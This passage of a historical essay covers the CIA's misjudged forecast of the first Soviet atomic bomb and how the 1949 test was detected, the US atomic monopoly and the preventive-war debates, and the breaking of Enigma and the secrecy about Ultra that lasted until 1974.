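The analysts also missed what the calcium implied about the type of reactor. The Soviet purity limits were strict enough for a reactor that uses graphite to slow its neutrons. A reactor that instead uses heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, can run on much less pure uranium. But the analysts had definite proof of a large Soviet heavy-water programme and had not heard even a rumour of suitable graphite. In his covering note to the July 1949 estimate, Gordon Arneson of the State Department called this the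 first reliable intelligence on the Soviet programme. He reasoned that if the Soviets used only heavy water, they could not have a bomb before mid-1951. But Kurchatov had told Stalin in 1946 that he had chosen graphite because it was quicker, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. Arneson also had evidence of a finished Soviet plant that looked designed to extract plutonium, but he suggested that the Soviets might have built it before they had any plutonium to extract.

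The calcium showed that the programme was large and well supplied. Analysts could not have worked out the date of the first test from this, but it was a good reason to treat January 1950 as the likely date instead of the worst case.

The British and Americans also tried to use the calcium for sabotage. In 1948 they planned to have an agent at Bitterfeld add a form of boron that absorbs neutrons very strongly, in amounts that routine checks would probably miss. Then Bitterfeld stopped distilling for a year, so the agent would have had to put much more boron into the undistilled calcium. He refused because he thought the Russians would catch him. The Soviet test made the plan pointless.

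### Explanations for the mistake

Lowenhaupt called it hubris, writing that nobody in his section considered that the Soviets might be planning with full engineering information, or that the American ore estimate might be wrong. A week after Truman's announcement, Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, made a similar complaint to Hillenkoetter, blaming forecasts that rested entirely on prewar geology.

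Lowenhaupt's section chased the Bitterfeld reports for years and checked them against shipping papers, laboratory tests and wartime aerial photographs. His account fits badly with Steury's suggestion that the analysts, as scientists, were uncomfortable with agents' reports and preferred hard data. The analysts believed the calcium figures, but they believed the ore figures more. The Americans did distrust their few agents inside the Soviet Union, fearing that Moscow had turned them, but the CIA only began to recruit those agents in 1949.

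The Office of Reports and Estimates was also busy with matters that seemed more urgent, such as the Berlin blockade and the Italian election. It wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949 and devoted none of them to the Soviet bomb, which got one paragraph in ORE 3/1. Burr thinks the office had lost touch with scientific intelligence, which would explain why it repeated the 1953 date when other American officials were already studying radioactive dust from the test. That doesn't explain the mistakes of specialists like Lowenhaupt, but attention probably did matter. In a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, Houghton points out that the Americans had watched the German bomb programme closely during the war and had judged it correctly.

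Contempt for Soviet science explains Groves's public estimates better than it explains the CIA's. Groves justified his by citing the state of the Soviet economy and his low opinion of Soviet engineers and scientists. The CIA's analysts put more weight on uranium ore, and thought the lack of it cancelled out any Soviet gains from German scientists or spying.

American intelligence also underrated Soviet spies. As late as July 1950, months after Klaus Fuchs was arrested, CIA analysts held that the Soviet Union had gained nothing from its agents in the Manhattan Project. Even if those agents saved the Soviet Union two years, not knowing about them explains only about half of the error in the 1953 date.

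The ore estimate probably contributed most to the error, because the analysts used it to dismiss the other evidence. But the estimate alone doesn't explain the choice of 1953, since the British Joint Intelligence Committee based its forecast on the same ore shortage and still expected a bomb two and a half years earlier.

### Alert number 112

The Americans found out about the test because the Air Force had started looking for one. In September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, gave the Air Force the job of detecting foreign atomic explosions. The unit doing the work wanted $30 million for research, but the Pentagon's research board cut this first to $12 million and then to $6 million, according to Northrup and Rock's account in a CIA journal. The cuts left mainly the cheapest method, collecting radioactive dust.

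On 3 September 1949 a WB-29, a bomber converted for weather reconnaissance, flew from Japan to Alaska with a filter paper exposed to the air at 18,000 feet. Technicians in Alaska measured 85 radioactive counts a minute on the paper. The alert threshold was 50, which the Air Force had lowered from 100 a month earlier. A second paper from the same flight measured 153. This was the 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111.

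Repeated measurements increasingly indicated that the dust came from recent fission. By 16 September the Air Force had flown 92 special missions, from Guam to the North Pole and from California to the British Isles, and collected more than 500 radioactive samples. Hillenkoetter was still cautious in the CIA's *Report of Surveilance* (1949), which he gave to Truman on 9 September. He listed an atomic explosion in Asia first among the possible causes, but also included a volcano and gases from the American plutonium plant at Hanford.

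Chemists at a private company called Tracerlab dated the explosion to the last days of August. Fission produces a known mixture of radioactive elements that decay at different speeds, so their proportions in a sample show how old it is. Los Alamos confirmed that the material was fresh. The Naval Research Laboratory later separated plutonium from rainwater in Alaska, and its composition indicated a bomb rather than a reactor accident. Seismic and acoustic stations had not detected the test, though a closer look at the acoustic records later gave the place, the time and a yield of about 20 kilotons. Without the filters, the United States would probably not have detected the test that month.

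A panel under Vannevar Bush accepted the findings. On 23 September officials met to discuss what Truman should announce, and some wanted a few more days for chemical analysis. During the meeting a telephone caller warned that a rumour of the test would be public within an hour, and the White House released the statement at once. The Soviet Union had kept its test secret for 25 days.

Before the test, Soviet leaders had hinted that they already had the bomb. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, declared in November 1947 that its secret had "long ceased to be a secret". In Gordin's explanation, a false claim might deter an American attack while the Soviet Union had no bomb, and a real test might provoke an attack before the country had a stockpile. Even after Truman's announcement, Soviet leaders did not admit to a test and tried to give the impression that they had had the bomb since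 1947. They learned how the Americans had found out only when spies in the British embassy told them.

### An error of a few months?

On 17 October 1949 Hillenkoetter told the congressional committee on atomic energy that the CIA had not been taken by surprise, because its estimate was wrong by only "a few months". The committee's chairman, Senator Brian McMahon, answered by reading out the forecast that named mid-1953 as the most probable date. Senator Eugene Milliken called it a "very bad mis-estimate". Representative Chester Holifield defended Hillenkoetter, saying that nobody could order intelligence from Russia like groceries.

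Hillenkoetter put the error at about ten months by measuring from mid-1950, the earliest date in the forecasts. But he had told Truman that a bomb by then was only "remotely possible". The date he had called most probable, mid-1953, was three years and ten months too late.

The CIA's earliest date is arguably a fairer test of its forecast, because military planners used these estimates and wanted to be on the safe side. The forecast still failed, since the bomb came before even that date. In October 1945 Szilard guessed that the Soviets would need six years, which was wrong by a little over two years. His guess was closer than the CIA's most probable date, though he had none of its reports.

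## What the United States did while it alone had the bomb

During the first half of its monopoly, the United States never had more than 13 atomic bombs. The official totals come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993), which added the 1949 figure to earlier ones already public.

| Year | Bombs in the stockpile | Bombs built that year | Total explosive power (megatons) |
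|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 4.19 |

Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher totals for the same years: 6, 11, 32, 110 and 235. The stockpile grew so quickly after 1947 that a difference between June and December counts could explain much of the gap. In both series, more than four-fifths of the bombs were added in the last two years.

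### Why there were so few

Truman did not learn how small the stockpile was until 1947. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) quotes a witness who remembered that the president "looked grim and gray". Truman's military planners thought they would need about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union.

The first problem was producing material for bombs. After the war, Groves struggled to hold together the parts of the Manhattan Project that produced uranium and plutonium, and for a time technical trouble seemed likely to close at least part of the Hanford plant. Hanford also made the polonium for the bombs' initiators. Polonium loses half its radioactivity in about four and a half months, so even a finished bomb regularly needed new initiators.

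The bombs also resembled laboratory instruments. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, an officer recalls that scientists and engineers put each one together by hand from components, and that the batteries needed constant checking. A special team would assemble each bomb only when the order came to use it, and in 1947 there were too few teams even for the bombs that existed.

Each atomic bomb weighed about four tons, and an ordinary B-29 could not hold one until mechanics had rebuilt its bomb bay. The first conversion took 6,000 hours of work, according to *Wendover's Atomic Secret* in Smithsonian Magazine, and the Air Force converted 65 aircraft in all. Only 23 were still operational at the end of 1946. They could not fly from the United States to Soviet cities and back, so the war plans relied on bases in Britain, Egypt and India.

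The shortage was partly a choice. *Building a Strategic Air Force* (Moody 1995) explains that the United States decided only at the end of 1947 to create a strong atomic bomber force, and that tight budgets then slowed the work. The growth from 13 bombs to 170 in two years came partly from greater effort and partly from new designs, tested in 1948, that got more bombs out of the same material.

### The argument for attacking first

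Because the American monopoly would not last, some Americans concluded that the United States should fight a preventive war, attacking the Soviet Union before it had atomic bombs. The mathematician John von Neumann thought war would be inevitable once the Soviet Union had the bomb, so he wanted to attack as soon as possible. *Historical Trends on Preemption* also links the argument to Winston Churchill and the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Russell proposed threatening war unless Stalin accepted international control of atomic energy.

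Preventive war had support inside the armed forces. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes an April 1948 memo in which Admiral Ralph Ofstie urged the Navy's senior advisory board to favour a preventive war fought largely with atomic weapons. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, argued that an enemy commits an act of war when it builds a force meant to destroy you, so destroying that force first is self-defence.

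The proposal reached the White House at least once. In December 1947 a board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll, under Karl Compton of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported that attack would be the only generally effective defence against atomic weapons, and that the United States should be ready to strike before an enemy could do serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, bracketed these paragraphs so that Truman would consider them carefully, and told him that the decision was a political one. James Forrestal, the defence secretary, attached a letter about a law that would make it the president's duty to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack. Such an order would mean striking first, and Gentile reads the word "retaliation" as a hedge.

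Preventive war never became policy, but historians disagree about how much support it had. The strategist Bernard Brodie, who lived through the debate, remembered its supporters as a "very small but earnest minority". The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in his article *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), argues that such thinking was more common and reached higher in the government, because officials saw their nuclear lead as losing value every year. The Bikini episode gives his view some support, since the Joint Chiefs did not try to talk Truman out of the idea.

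Truman gave a moral explanation for rejecting preventive war, writing in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace" and that the United States did not believe in aggression. Gentile warns that Truman was attributing ideas from the 1950s to the 1940s, when the military planned to win a war and gave much less thought to deterring one. But Gentile accepts that the American ideal of never striking first made advocates of preventive war cautious about openly saying what they wanted.

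There were also practical objections to an atomic attack. In May 1949 a committee working for the Joint Chiefs examined a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry but would not break public morale, and might unite the population behind the government. The committee's main finding was that such an attack would not defeat the Soviet Union, and Holloway notes that the Joint Chiefs included this in their next emergency war plan. A year earlier, the United States had fewer than 70 bombs.

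The Red Army could meanwhile have taken much of Western Europe, as American studies predicted it would. Under the first war plans, American troops would have left the continent, and from 1948 the planners hoped to retreat to the Rhine and hold there. So a preventive war would probably have begun with the loss of the countries the United States most wanted to protect. Americans would also have had to start another world war almost as soon as they had finished the last one.

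Waiting also seemed to carry little risk, since the CIA expected the monopoly to last until 1953. Anyone who wanted to attack before the first Soviet test would have had to persuade Truman to act years before it seemed necessary. The most public calls for preventive war came in August 1950, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb. Francis Matthews, the secretary of the Navy, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Anderson recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the Air Force chief of staff removed him from his post.

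### Baruch, Berlin and Eastern Europe

The United States also tried to trade its monopoly for a permanent settlement. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would control every dangerous stage of atomic work, from the uranium mine onwards. It would inspect all countries and could punish violators, and no government could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs to come first. It and Poland abstained when the plan came to a vote that December, and the plan was never adopted.

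The military history site Weapons and Warfare calls the American offer generous in the circumstances, but adds that Moscow saw it as a way to obstruct the Soviet programme while leaving the Americans the option of keeping their weapons. Moscow had grounds for suspicion, because the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and laboratories to foreigners while the United States still had bombs, and American scientists would have known how to make more even after giving them up. The Soviet plan to disarm first was just as unattractive to Washington, which would have had no means of checking what was happening inside the Soviet Union. Stalin had begun his crash programme ten months before Baruch spoke, and had good reason to expect a bomb of his own if he waited.

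The monopoly did not loosen Stalin's hold on Eastern Europe. Communist governments took power across the region between 1945 and 1948, including in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. Finland was the main exception. Stalin's troops were already in most of these countries, and removing them would have meant a war that American planners did not think they could win quickly.

In June 1948 Soviet forces cut the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin. Truman sent B-29s to Britain the following month. Newspapers called them atomic bombers, although none had been modified to carry an atomic bomb. The Western allies supplied the city by air until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. American officials believed afterwards that a show of atomic strength had worked. The airlift is a simpler explanation for why Stalin gave up, since it defeated the purpose of the blockade. The bomb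 may still help to explain why Soviet fighters harassed the transport aircraft but did not shoot them down.

Churchill thought the bomb had done far more than that. In a speech in Boston in March 1949, he said it was certain that without the American bomb, Europe would have fallen to communism and London would have been bombarded. But Stalin may never have intended to invade. American studies at the time concluded that the Soviet Union would avoid a major war for several years and would probably get into one only by miscalculating. The Soviet Union's wartime losses also gave Stalin reason to be cautious, regardless of the bomb.

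In *Stalin and the Bomb*, Holloway argues that the American monopoly made Stalin more careful about using force, because he did not want to provoke a war, but also less willing to compromise, because he did not want to look frightened. This reading seems the most convincing, since it can explain both his restraint towards the airlift and his stubbornness over the Baruch Plan. It also means that the monopoly could have been a disadvantage in negotiations, where American leaders had most hoped to use it.

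### After the Soviet test

The first Soviet test pushed the United States to look for a new lead. The hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms, was expected to be about 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. A committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme to build it, but Truman ordered the work to proceed on 31 January 1950. On the same day he told the secretaries of state and defence to review American strategy "in the light of the probable fission bomb capability" of the Soviet Union, according to the State Department record quoted in *ISSA Proceedings 1998* (1998).

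According to *America's Cold Warrior*, Paul Nitze of the State Department led the review from February to April 1950. His team's report, NSC 68, called for a huge military build-up. The team thought the danger would be greatest in 1954, when they expected the Soviet Union to have about 200 atomic bombs. They considered preventive war as one of four courses and rejected it. They judged that an atomic attack would not make the Kremlin surrender, that Soviet forces could still occupy most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find a first strike repugnant. These were much the same objections as before the Soviet test, although the United States now had far more bombs.

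Truman had not approved NSC 68 when North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and it took the war to turn it into policy. Until then, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*, the report had seemed likely to be forgotten. The political scientist Benjamin Fordham credits NSC 68 with ending the administration's efforts to hold down military spending, which, adjusted for inflation, has never returned to its earlier level. The invasion did so much to release the money that it is hard to tell how much the Soviet bomb contributed to the build-up.

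The evidence that the Soviet bomb emboldened Stalin to back the invasion of South Korea is weak. Burr cites the Russian scholar Evgueni Bajanov, who wrote that Stalin "was now more confident of the Communist bloc's strength", but that sentence does not mention the bomb. Bajanov did list the bomb among Stalin's reasons, along with the communist victory in China and signs that the United States would not fight in Asia. Either of the other two could have changed Stalin's mind without a nuclear test, and China's revolution had also removed the main hostile power on North Korea's border. The bomb probably made the decision easier, but the evidence does not show that Stalin would have refused without it.

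When the Korean War began, the United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could drop them on Soviet targets. Soviet bombers could reach the United States only on one-way flights. This advantage did not prevent North Korea's invasion of the South. The United States fought for three years without using the bomb and settled for an armistice line close to where the war had started. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) disputes the belief that nuclear advantage gave governments leverage in later confrontations, including the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962.

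The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead that would let its holder achieve complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage. Some people think the United States had one in the late 1940s and chose not to use it. The best argument for this view is that a government determined to dominate would have kept the plants running at wartime speed, and could have had hundreds of bombs by 1948. Such a government would still have needed bombers that could get past Soviet fighters, a way to deal with the Red Army, and a public willing to kill millions of people in a country that had not attacked them. The stockpile did not pass the planners' figure of 400 bombs until 1951, two years after the monopoly ended.

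## The reading of Enigma and the secrecy kept about it until 1974

The American atomic monopoly lasted four years after the bombing of Hiroshima made the weapon public. A government that reads an enemy's messages can lose its advantage much sooner, because the enemy can change its cipher within weeks of finding out. Codebreakers therefore have to hide the fact that they have succeeded as well as how they did it.

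Polish codebreakers first read German Enigma messages at the turn of 1932 and 1933, and British codebreakers followed in January 1940. Germany surrendered in May 1945 without having found out, and there is no good evidence that any country outside the alliance could read the German army's version before then. The monopoly therefore lasted a little over twelve years from the Polish success, or five years and four months from the British one. The secrecy ended in 1974, when a retired British officer published a book on the subject, about 42 years after the Polish success and 34 after the British one.

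### How Enigma enciphered a letter

Enigma looked like a typewriter with a panel of 26 lamps. When the operator pressed a key, a lamp lit up behind a different letter, which he wrote down. The current went from the key through a plugboard, where cables swapped pairs of letters, and then through three rotors, wheels with scrambled wiring inside. A reflector at the far end sent it back through the rotors and plugboard by another route to the lamp. The right-hand rotor moved one place with every keystroke and sometimes moved its neighbour too, so typing the same letter several times gave no obvious pattern.

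Businesses could buy an Enigma from the early 1920s, as the American historian of codebreaking David Kahn noted in the New York Times in December 1974. The German forces added the plugboard from 1927, according to the museum at Bletchley Park, the country house north of London where the British codebreakers worked. From the end of 1938, army operators used three rotors out of a set of five, which they could arrange in 60 ways. Each rotor could start at any of 26 letters, which gives 17,576 starting positions. Ten cables could join 20 of the 26 letters in about 150 million million ways. Multiplying these gives the number of settings:

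60 × 17,576 × 150,738,274,937,250 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁰

Anyone trying a million settings a second would need about five million years to try them all.

### Testing a guess

Enigma's reflector let operators encipher and decipher a message with the same settings. But it also sent the current back along a different path, so the machine could never encipher a letter as itself. Codebreakers used this to test guesses about what a message said.

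Suppose an intercepted message contains the letters KTWEBRTXEH, and a codebreaker suspects that six of them in a row encrypt WETTER, the German word for weather. The word could start at any of the first five letters.

| Starts at letter | Intercepted letters | Guess | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | KTWEBR | WETTER | Impossible, R matches R |
| 2 | TWEBRT | WETTER | Possible, no letter matches |
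| 3 | WEBRTX | WETTER | Impossible, W and E match |
| 4 | EBRTXE | WETTER | Impossible, T matches T |
| 5 | BRTXEH | WETTER | Impossible, T and E match |

Real messages seldom gave such a clean result with a short word. A six-letter word passes this test by chance in about 79% of the wrong places, while a 30-letter phrase passes in only 31%. German operators used many long phrases, because they opened weather reports the same way every day and wrote out officers' full titles.

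The bombe, an electromechanical machine that Alan Turing designed in 1939 and Gordon Welchman improved in 1940, searched for the rotor settings that could have produced the guessed text. In the placement that survives above, Enigma turned W into T, E into W and T into E in its first three keystrokes, and these pairs form a loop. Suppose the plugboard joined W to A. For any rotor setting, the known wiring then determines which letter the plugboard joined to T, which determines the letter joined to E, which determines the letter joined to W. If this last letter is not A, the assumption is wrong, because a cable can't join W to two letters. If all 26 assumptions about W fail, the rotor setting is wrong too, and the bombe moves to the next one. One loop eliminates only about a third of the wrong settings, so the codebreakers looked for phrases that gave several loops.

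The codebreakers did not have to search through the plugboard's 150 million million arrangements. That left about a million rotor settings, and a bombe could work through the 17,576 positions of one rotor order in about twenty minutes. The head of the British Secret Intelligence Service put £100,000 into the machines, according to RUSI's *Poland's Decisive Role in Cracking Enigma and Transforming the UK's SIGINT Operations*. In his review *The Ultra Secret by F.W. Winterbotham*, which the CIA kept secret until 1996, the American cryptologist Louis Tordella counted almost 200 British bombes by 1944 and over 100 American ones.

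### From Warsaw to Bletchley Park

According to Kahn, Polish codebreakers noticed on 15 July 1928 that the letter frequencies in German army messages had changed, and concluded that the army had started using Enigma. In 1932 three young mathematicians, Marian Rejewski, Jerzy Różycki and Henryk Zygalski, joined the work. Hans-Thilo Schmidt, an employee of the German cipher office, had sold documents about the machine to French intelligence, which passed them to Warsaw. The documents did not show how the rotors were wired, but Rejewski worked out the wiring mathematically, using the fact that German operators enciphered the three-letter starting position of each message twice.

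Britain received two of the French documents in 1931 but showed no great interest in working with the French, according to the official history quoted by Coldspur, a website on wartime intelligence. Frank Birch, who later ran Bletchley's naval section, recalled hearing when war broke out that "all German codes were unbreakable", a remark quoted by National History Day.

Poland kept its success against Enigma from its allies for six and a half years. When the German army went from three available rotors to five, the number of possible rotor orders rose tenfold, and Poland could not afford enough machines to keep up. In late July 1939, five weeks before the German invasion, the Poles showed French and British visitors what they had done and gave them reconstructed Enigmas. This helped the British technically and showed them that Enigma could be broken.

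Access to Enigma traffic was never permanent. In May 1940 the Germans stopped enciphering the starting position twice, which made most of the Polish methods useless. Bletchley read the main air force key again within weeks by exploiting operators' careless habits, and the improved bombes arrived in August. Each German network had its own keys, and Coldspur stresses that the codebreakers never read many of them.

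The German navy was more careful, so Bletchley's codebreakers needed captured documents as well as guesses. On 9 May 1941 British sailors boarded the submarine U-110 and took its Enigma and cipher papers. The British could read U-boat messages 41 hours after transmission by September and 26 hours after transmission by October, according to an article from the Naval Submarine League, an American association.

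On 1 February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats began to use a fourth rotor, and Bletchley could not read their messages for more than ten months. It began reading them again on 13 December, with the help of code books that British sailors, two of whom drowned, had taken from the sinking U-559 in October. The books covered short weather reports, which the U-boats sent with the fourth rotor in a neutral position, so the machine worked like the older one and the three-rotor bombes could attack it. German submarines sank far more ships in 1942 than in 1941, partly because Bletchley could not read their messages and partly because the United States had just entered the war and its coastal shipping was badly protected.

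### Colossus and the value of the decrypts

Army headquarters and Hitler's command used a different machine for their most important messages, the Lorenz teleprinter cipher, which the British called Tunny. It had twelve wheels and added a stream of apparently random characters to the text. In August 1941 a German operator sent a message of about 4,000 characters twice, with the same settings but small changes in wording. John Tiltman recovered the added stream from the two versions, and Bill Tutte deduced the structure of the machine, which nobody at Bletchley had seen. From early 1944, Colossus, a machine designed by the telephone engineer Tommy Flowers, helped find the wheel settings. It read the enciphered text from a fast paper tape, compared it electronically with possible wheel patterns, and counted how often a telltale statistical bias appeared. Colossus was one of the first electronic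 computers. Crypto Museum, a Dutch website, notes that official secrecy denied Flowers recognition after the war.

The value of the decrypts to the Allies is hard to measure. Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley and later led the official history, explained in a lecture (Hinsley 1992) that historians can establish fairly accurately what commanders learned from the decrypts and when, because the records began to open in the 1970s. The effect on the length of the war is guesswork. Hinsley thought the war might have lasted two to four years longer without the decrypts. Tordella and Kahn both accepted that they were extremely valuable but denied that they had won the war. Tordella pointed out that soldiers still had to do the fighting, and that Bletchley always had more messages than it could process.

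### Hiding the source

The British called the decrypts Ultra, and only a small circle knew where they came from. Frederick Winterbotham, an air force officer in the Secret Intelligence Service, set up Special Liaison Units to carry Ultra to commanders in the field. Staff at Bletchley generally knew only their own part of the work. In *A Personal Contribution to the Bombe Story*, Murray recalled that this was true even of cryptanalysts like her, who worked on breaking naval Enigma.

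The British also needed cover stories for what they learned from decrypts. Early in the war, intelligence officers presented decrypts as reports from an agent called Boniface. In 1940 radar plausibly explained why fighters seemed to be in the right place, and Tordella writes that this explanation fooled both the Germans and most of the English. Decrypts later told the British when supply ships would leave Italy for North Africa. Before attacking a convoy, they usually sent a reconnaissance aircraft so that the crews would see it and blame it for the attack. By one account, when there was no time for a flight, London sent a radio message congratulating an invented spy in Naples, in a cipher it expected the Germans to read.

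The Allies sometimes argued over whether to act on the decrypts. In 1943 the Admiralty worried about American plans to attack the submarines that refuelled other U-boats in remote parts of the Atlantic, because repeated successes there would be hard to explain. The US Navy went ahead and sank several. The records do not support Winterbotham's later claim that Churchill let German bombers destroy Coventry in November 1940 to protect the secret. The decrypts indicated that a large raid was coming but not where, and the British expected an attack on London.

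### Why German inquiries cleared Enigma

Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, noticed in 1941 that convoys were avoiding his patrols and asked the Naval War Staff whether the British had broken the cipher. The staff answered on 19 September that this "does not come into question", though it tightened security and ordered an investigation. Later inquiries also concluded that Enigma was secure.

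Ratcliff (2003) argued in *How Statistics Led the Germans to Believe Enigma Secure* that the number of settings gave the Germans false confidence. That number measures the work of trying every setting, which the bombe made unnecessary. The Germans knew that a simpler Enigma was vulnerable, because they were reading the messages of the Swiss, who used a commercial model without a plugboard. According to Crypto Museum, the Swiss found out that both the Allies and the Germans were reading their messages and built a replacement. The plugboard on their own military Enigma probably reassured the Germans, since it accounted for nearly all of the extra settings.

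The Germans accepted that the Allies had captured machines and key lists, but expected any damage to last only until the next change of keys, according to the blog Chris Intel Corner (2014). The blog adds that the German codebreaking departments disagreed about how secure Enigma was, and that historians have not studied the files in detail. Mistaken German trust in Enigma may therefore have been less uniform than most accounts suggest.

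The Germans could explain their losses without concluding that Enigma had been broken. According to Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security*, they blamed loose talk and secret agents when the British found and sank the battleship Bismarck with the help of Ultra, and they blamed radar when U-boat losses rose. Neither side asked its own codebreakers to attack its messages, according to StrategyPage's *Book Review*, though this would have been the most direct test of their security.

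The B-Dienst, the German navy's codebreaking service, was reading Naval Cypher No. 3, which the Allies used to control Atlantic convoys. Dönitz could have discovered Ultra this way, because the Admiralty sent its estimates of U-boat positions in that cipher. His staff studied these estimates early in 1943 and concluded that, with a few doubtful exceptions, the British could have got the positions from sightings, radar and radio direction-finding. Britain was also slow to suspect its own cipher, and replaced it only in June 1943, after Enigma decrypts helped show that the Germans were reading it.

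### The leak to Moscow

Britain gave the Soviet Union some intelligence from Ultra but disguised its origin. John Cairncross, who had already passed on the summary of the MAUD report, worked at Bletchley in 1942 and 1943 and smuggled decrypts to his Soviet contact, including material on German plans before the battle of Kursk in July 1943. The Soviet Union had other sources on Kursk, so it is uncertain how much his reports added.

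The Soviet government had good reason to keep quiet about Ultra, since exposing it would have helped Germany. The leak therefore did not end Ultra's usefulness, but it meant Moscow knew about British successes that London hid from its own public for another thirty years.

### The silence after 1945

On 31 July 1945 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which coordinated British intelligence, told the military chiefs that the existence of Ultra should "NEVER be disclosed". *Policing the Past* (2004) sets out GCHQ's two reasons from the archives. GCHQ wanted to protect its methods for use against future enemies, and it feared that Germans would say they had not been "well and fairly beaten", as many had claimed after 1918.

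British officials doubted that the secret would keep, because a historian who compared German orders with Allied reactions might notice that the Allies had responded faster than an agent could have reported. The committee decided to recruit official historians, tell them about Ultra and forbid them to mention it, while other officials checked the memoirs of generals and ministers. In June 1948 the head of the Secret Intelligence Service took Churchill to dinner to discuss Churchill's war memoirs. GCHQ worried that the exact text of a wartime telegram could help the Russians to break other British messages sent on the same day, and Churchill agreed to paraphrase the telegrams.

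The secret nearly came out several times. In 1946 an American inquiry revealed that the United States had read Japanese diplomatic ciphers before Pearl Harbor, which dismayed London because it invited questions about German ones. Thin Pinstriped Line's *Sir Winston Churchill and the 1960s Ultra Security Breach* (2025) reports that in 1958 GCHQ discovered that a government historian had sent an American colleague copies of Churchill's papers containing Enigma material. When the naval intelligence officer Donald McLachlan published a book in 1968, officials made him remove every reference to Ultra, and asterisks marked the gaps.

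Tens of thousands of people had worked on Ultra or on wartime deception, and the risk of a leak is supposed to grow with the number of people who know. The secret did reach Moscow during the war, but spies have no reason to publish, so the number of people who know does not predict when the public will find out. Most people at Bletchley also knew only a small part of the secret and could be prosecuted for talking.

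### The books of 1964 to 1974

The British writer David Irving learned of Ultra while researching a book published in 1964, but agreed to leave it out. In 1967 Władysław Kozaczuk described the Polish success in a book published in Warsaw, which few people in the West could read. Kahn's large history of codebreaking, published the same year, mentioned Ultra only once, apparently as another name for the American work on Japanese ciphers. Gustave Bertrand, the French officer who had bought Schmidt's documents, published his memoir in 1973, but it sold badly and hardly anyone in Britain noticed it. According to a review in *The German Enigma Cipher Machine*, the journalist Malcolm Muggeridge also mentioned the breaking of Enigma in his memoirs that year.

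By then the British government was losing control over what was published about wartime intelligence. In 1972 the Oxford historian J. C. Masterman had published an account of wartime deception despite the objections of the security services. Officials also knew that the journalist Anthony Cave Brown was close to finishing a long book that dealt with Ultra. Some of them wanted a success story to counter the memoirs of Kim Philby, a senior British intelligence officer who had spied for Moscow and made his old service look foolish. According to *Ultra revelations*, the government relaxed its ban somewhat in the spring of 1974, and Winterbotham received some official approval for *The Ultra Secret*, which appeared that year.

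Winterbotham wrote largely from memory and knew little about ciphers. He gave a false account of the Polish contribution and wrongly wrote that the Japanese navy had used Enigma. But his was the first account to reach a large English-speaking public, and historians had to reconsider much of what they had written about the war. The secrecy period would be seven years shorter if it ended with Kozaczuk's book, though in practice nearly everyone outside Poland still did not know the secret.

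### Did other countries still use Enigma?

Many accounts say Britain kept the secret because other governments were still using Enigma and Britain was reading their messages. Kahn suggested this cautiously in 1974, writing that "it seems" Britain had collected captured Enigmas and later sold them to emerging nations. *Policing the Past* gives a similar explanation, adding that the old machines were wearing out by the 1970s, so the secret was losing its value. Its source is a talk Kahn gave in Oxford in 2002, so the two accounts are not independent.

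The British Enigma expert Mark Baldwin looked for proof that Britain sold Enigma machines to third world countries and found only books that repeated the story, according to ScienceBlogs' *Did the British sell Enigmas to third world countries?*. When he asked an audience that included many experts, they knew of just two cases, 30 machines that had reached Israel and one from Argentina. Machines from Africa or the Middle East almost never appear in museums or at auctions, which is odd if Britain sold many there. Another objection in the article concerns how Britain could have read the messages if Churchill had ordered the bombes destroyed, but it is weaker because Britain kept about fifty of them.

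The evidence of continued use is better for East Germany. Station HYPO's *The Last Days of the Enigma* (2025) reports that the East German police still had Enigma in the early 1950s, although by then only in Berlin, and used it until 1955. RUSI's claim that the bombes had no intelligence value after the German surrender is therefore too sweeping. But East German messages can explain only the first ten years of secrecy.

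GCHQ's wish to hide its skill better explains the rest of the secrecy. Tordella complained in 1974 that Winterbotham had given foreign governments an accurate measure of what British and American codebreakers could do in the 1940s. Those governments could then estimate what the same agencies might do with modern computers, and replace their ciphers. The agencies had good reason to fear this, because the Soviet Union had changed its ciphers in 1948 and cut off their access. Keeping the Enigma work secret could therefore help the agencies continue to read other cipher machines.

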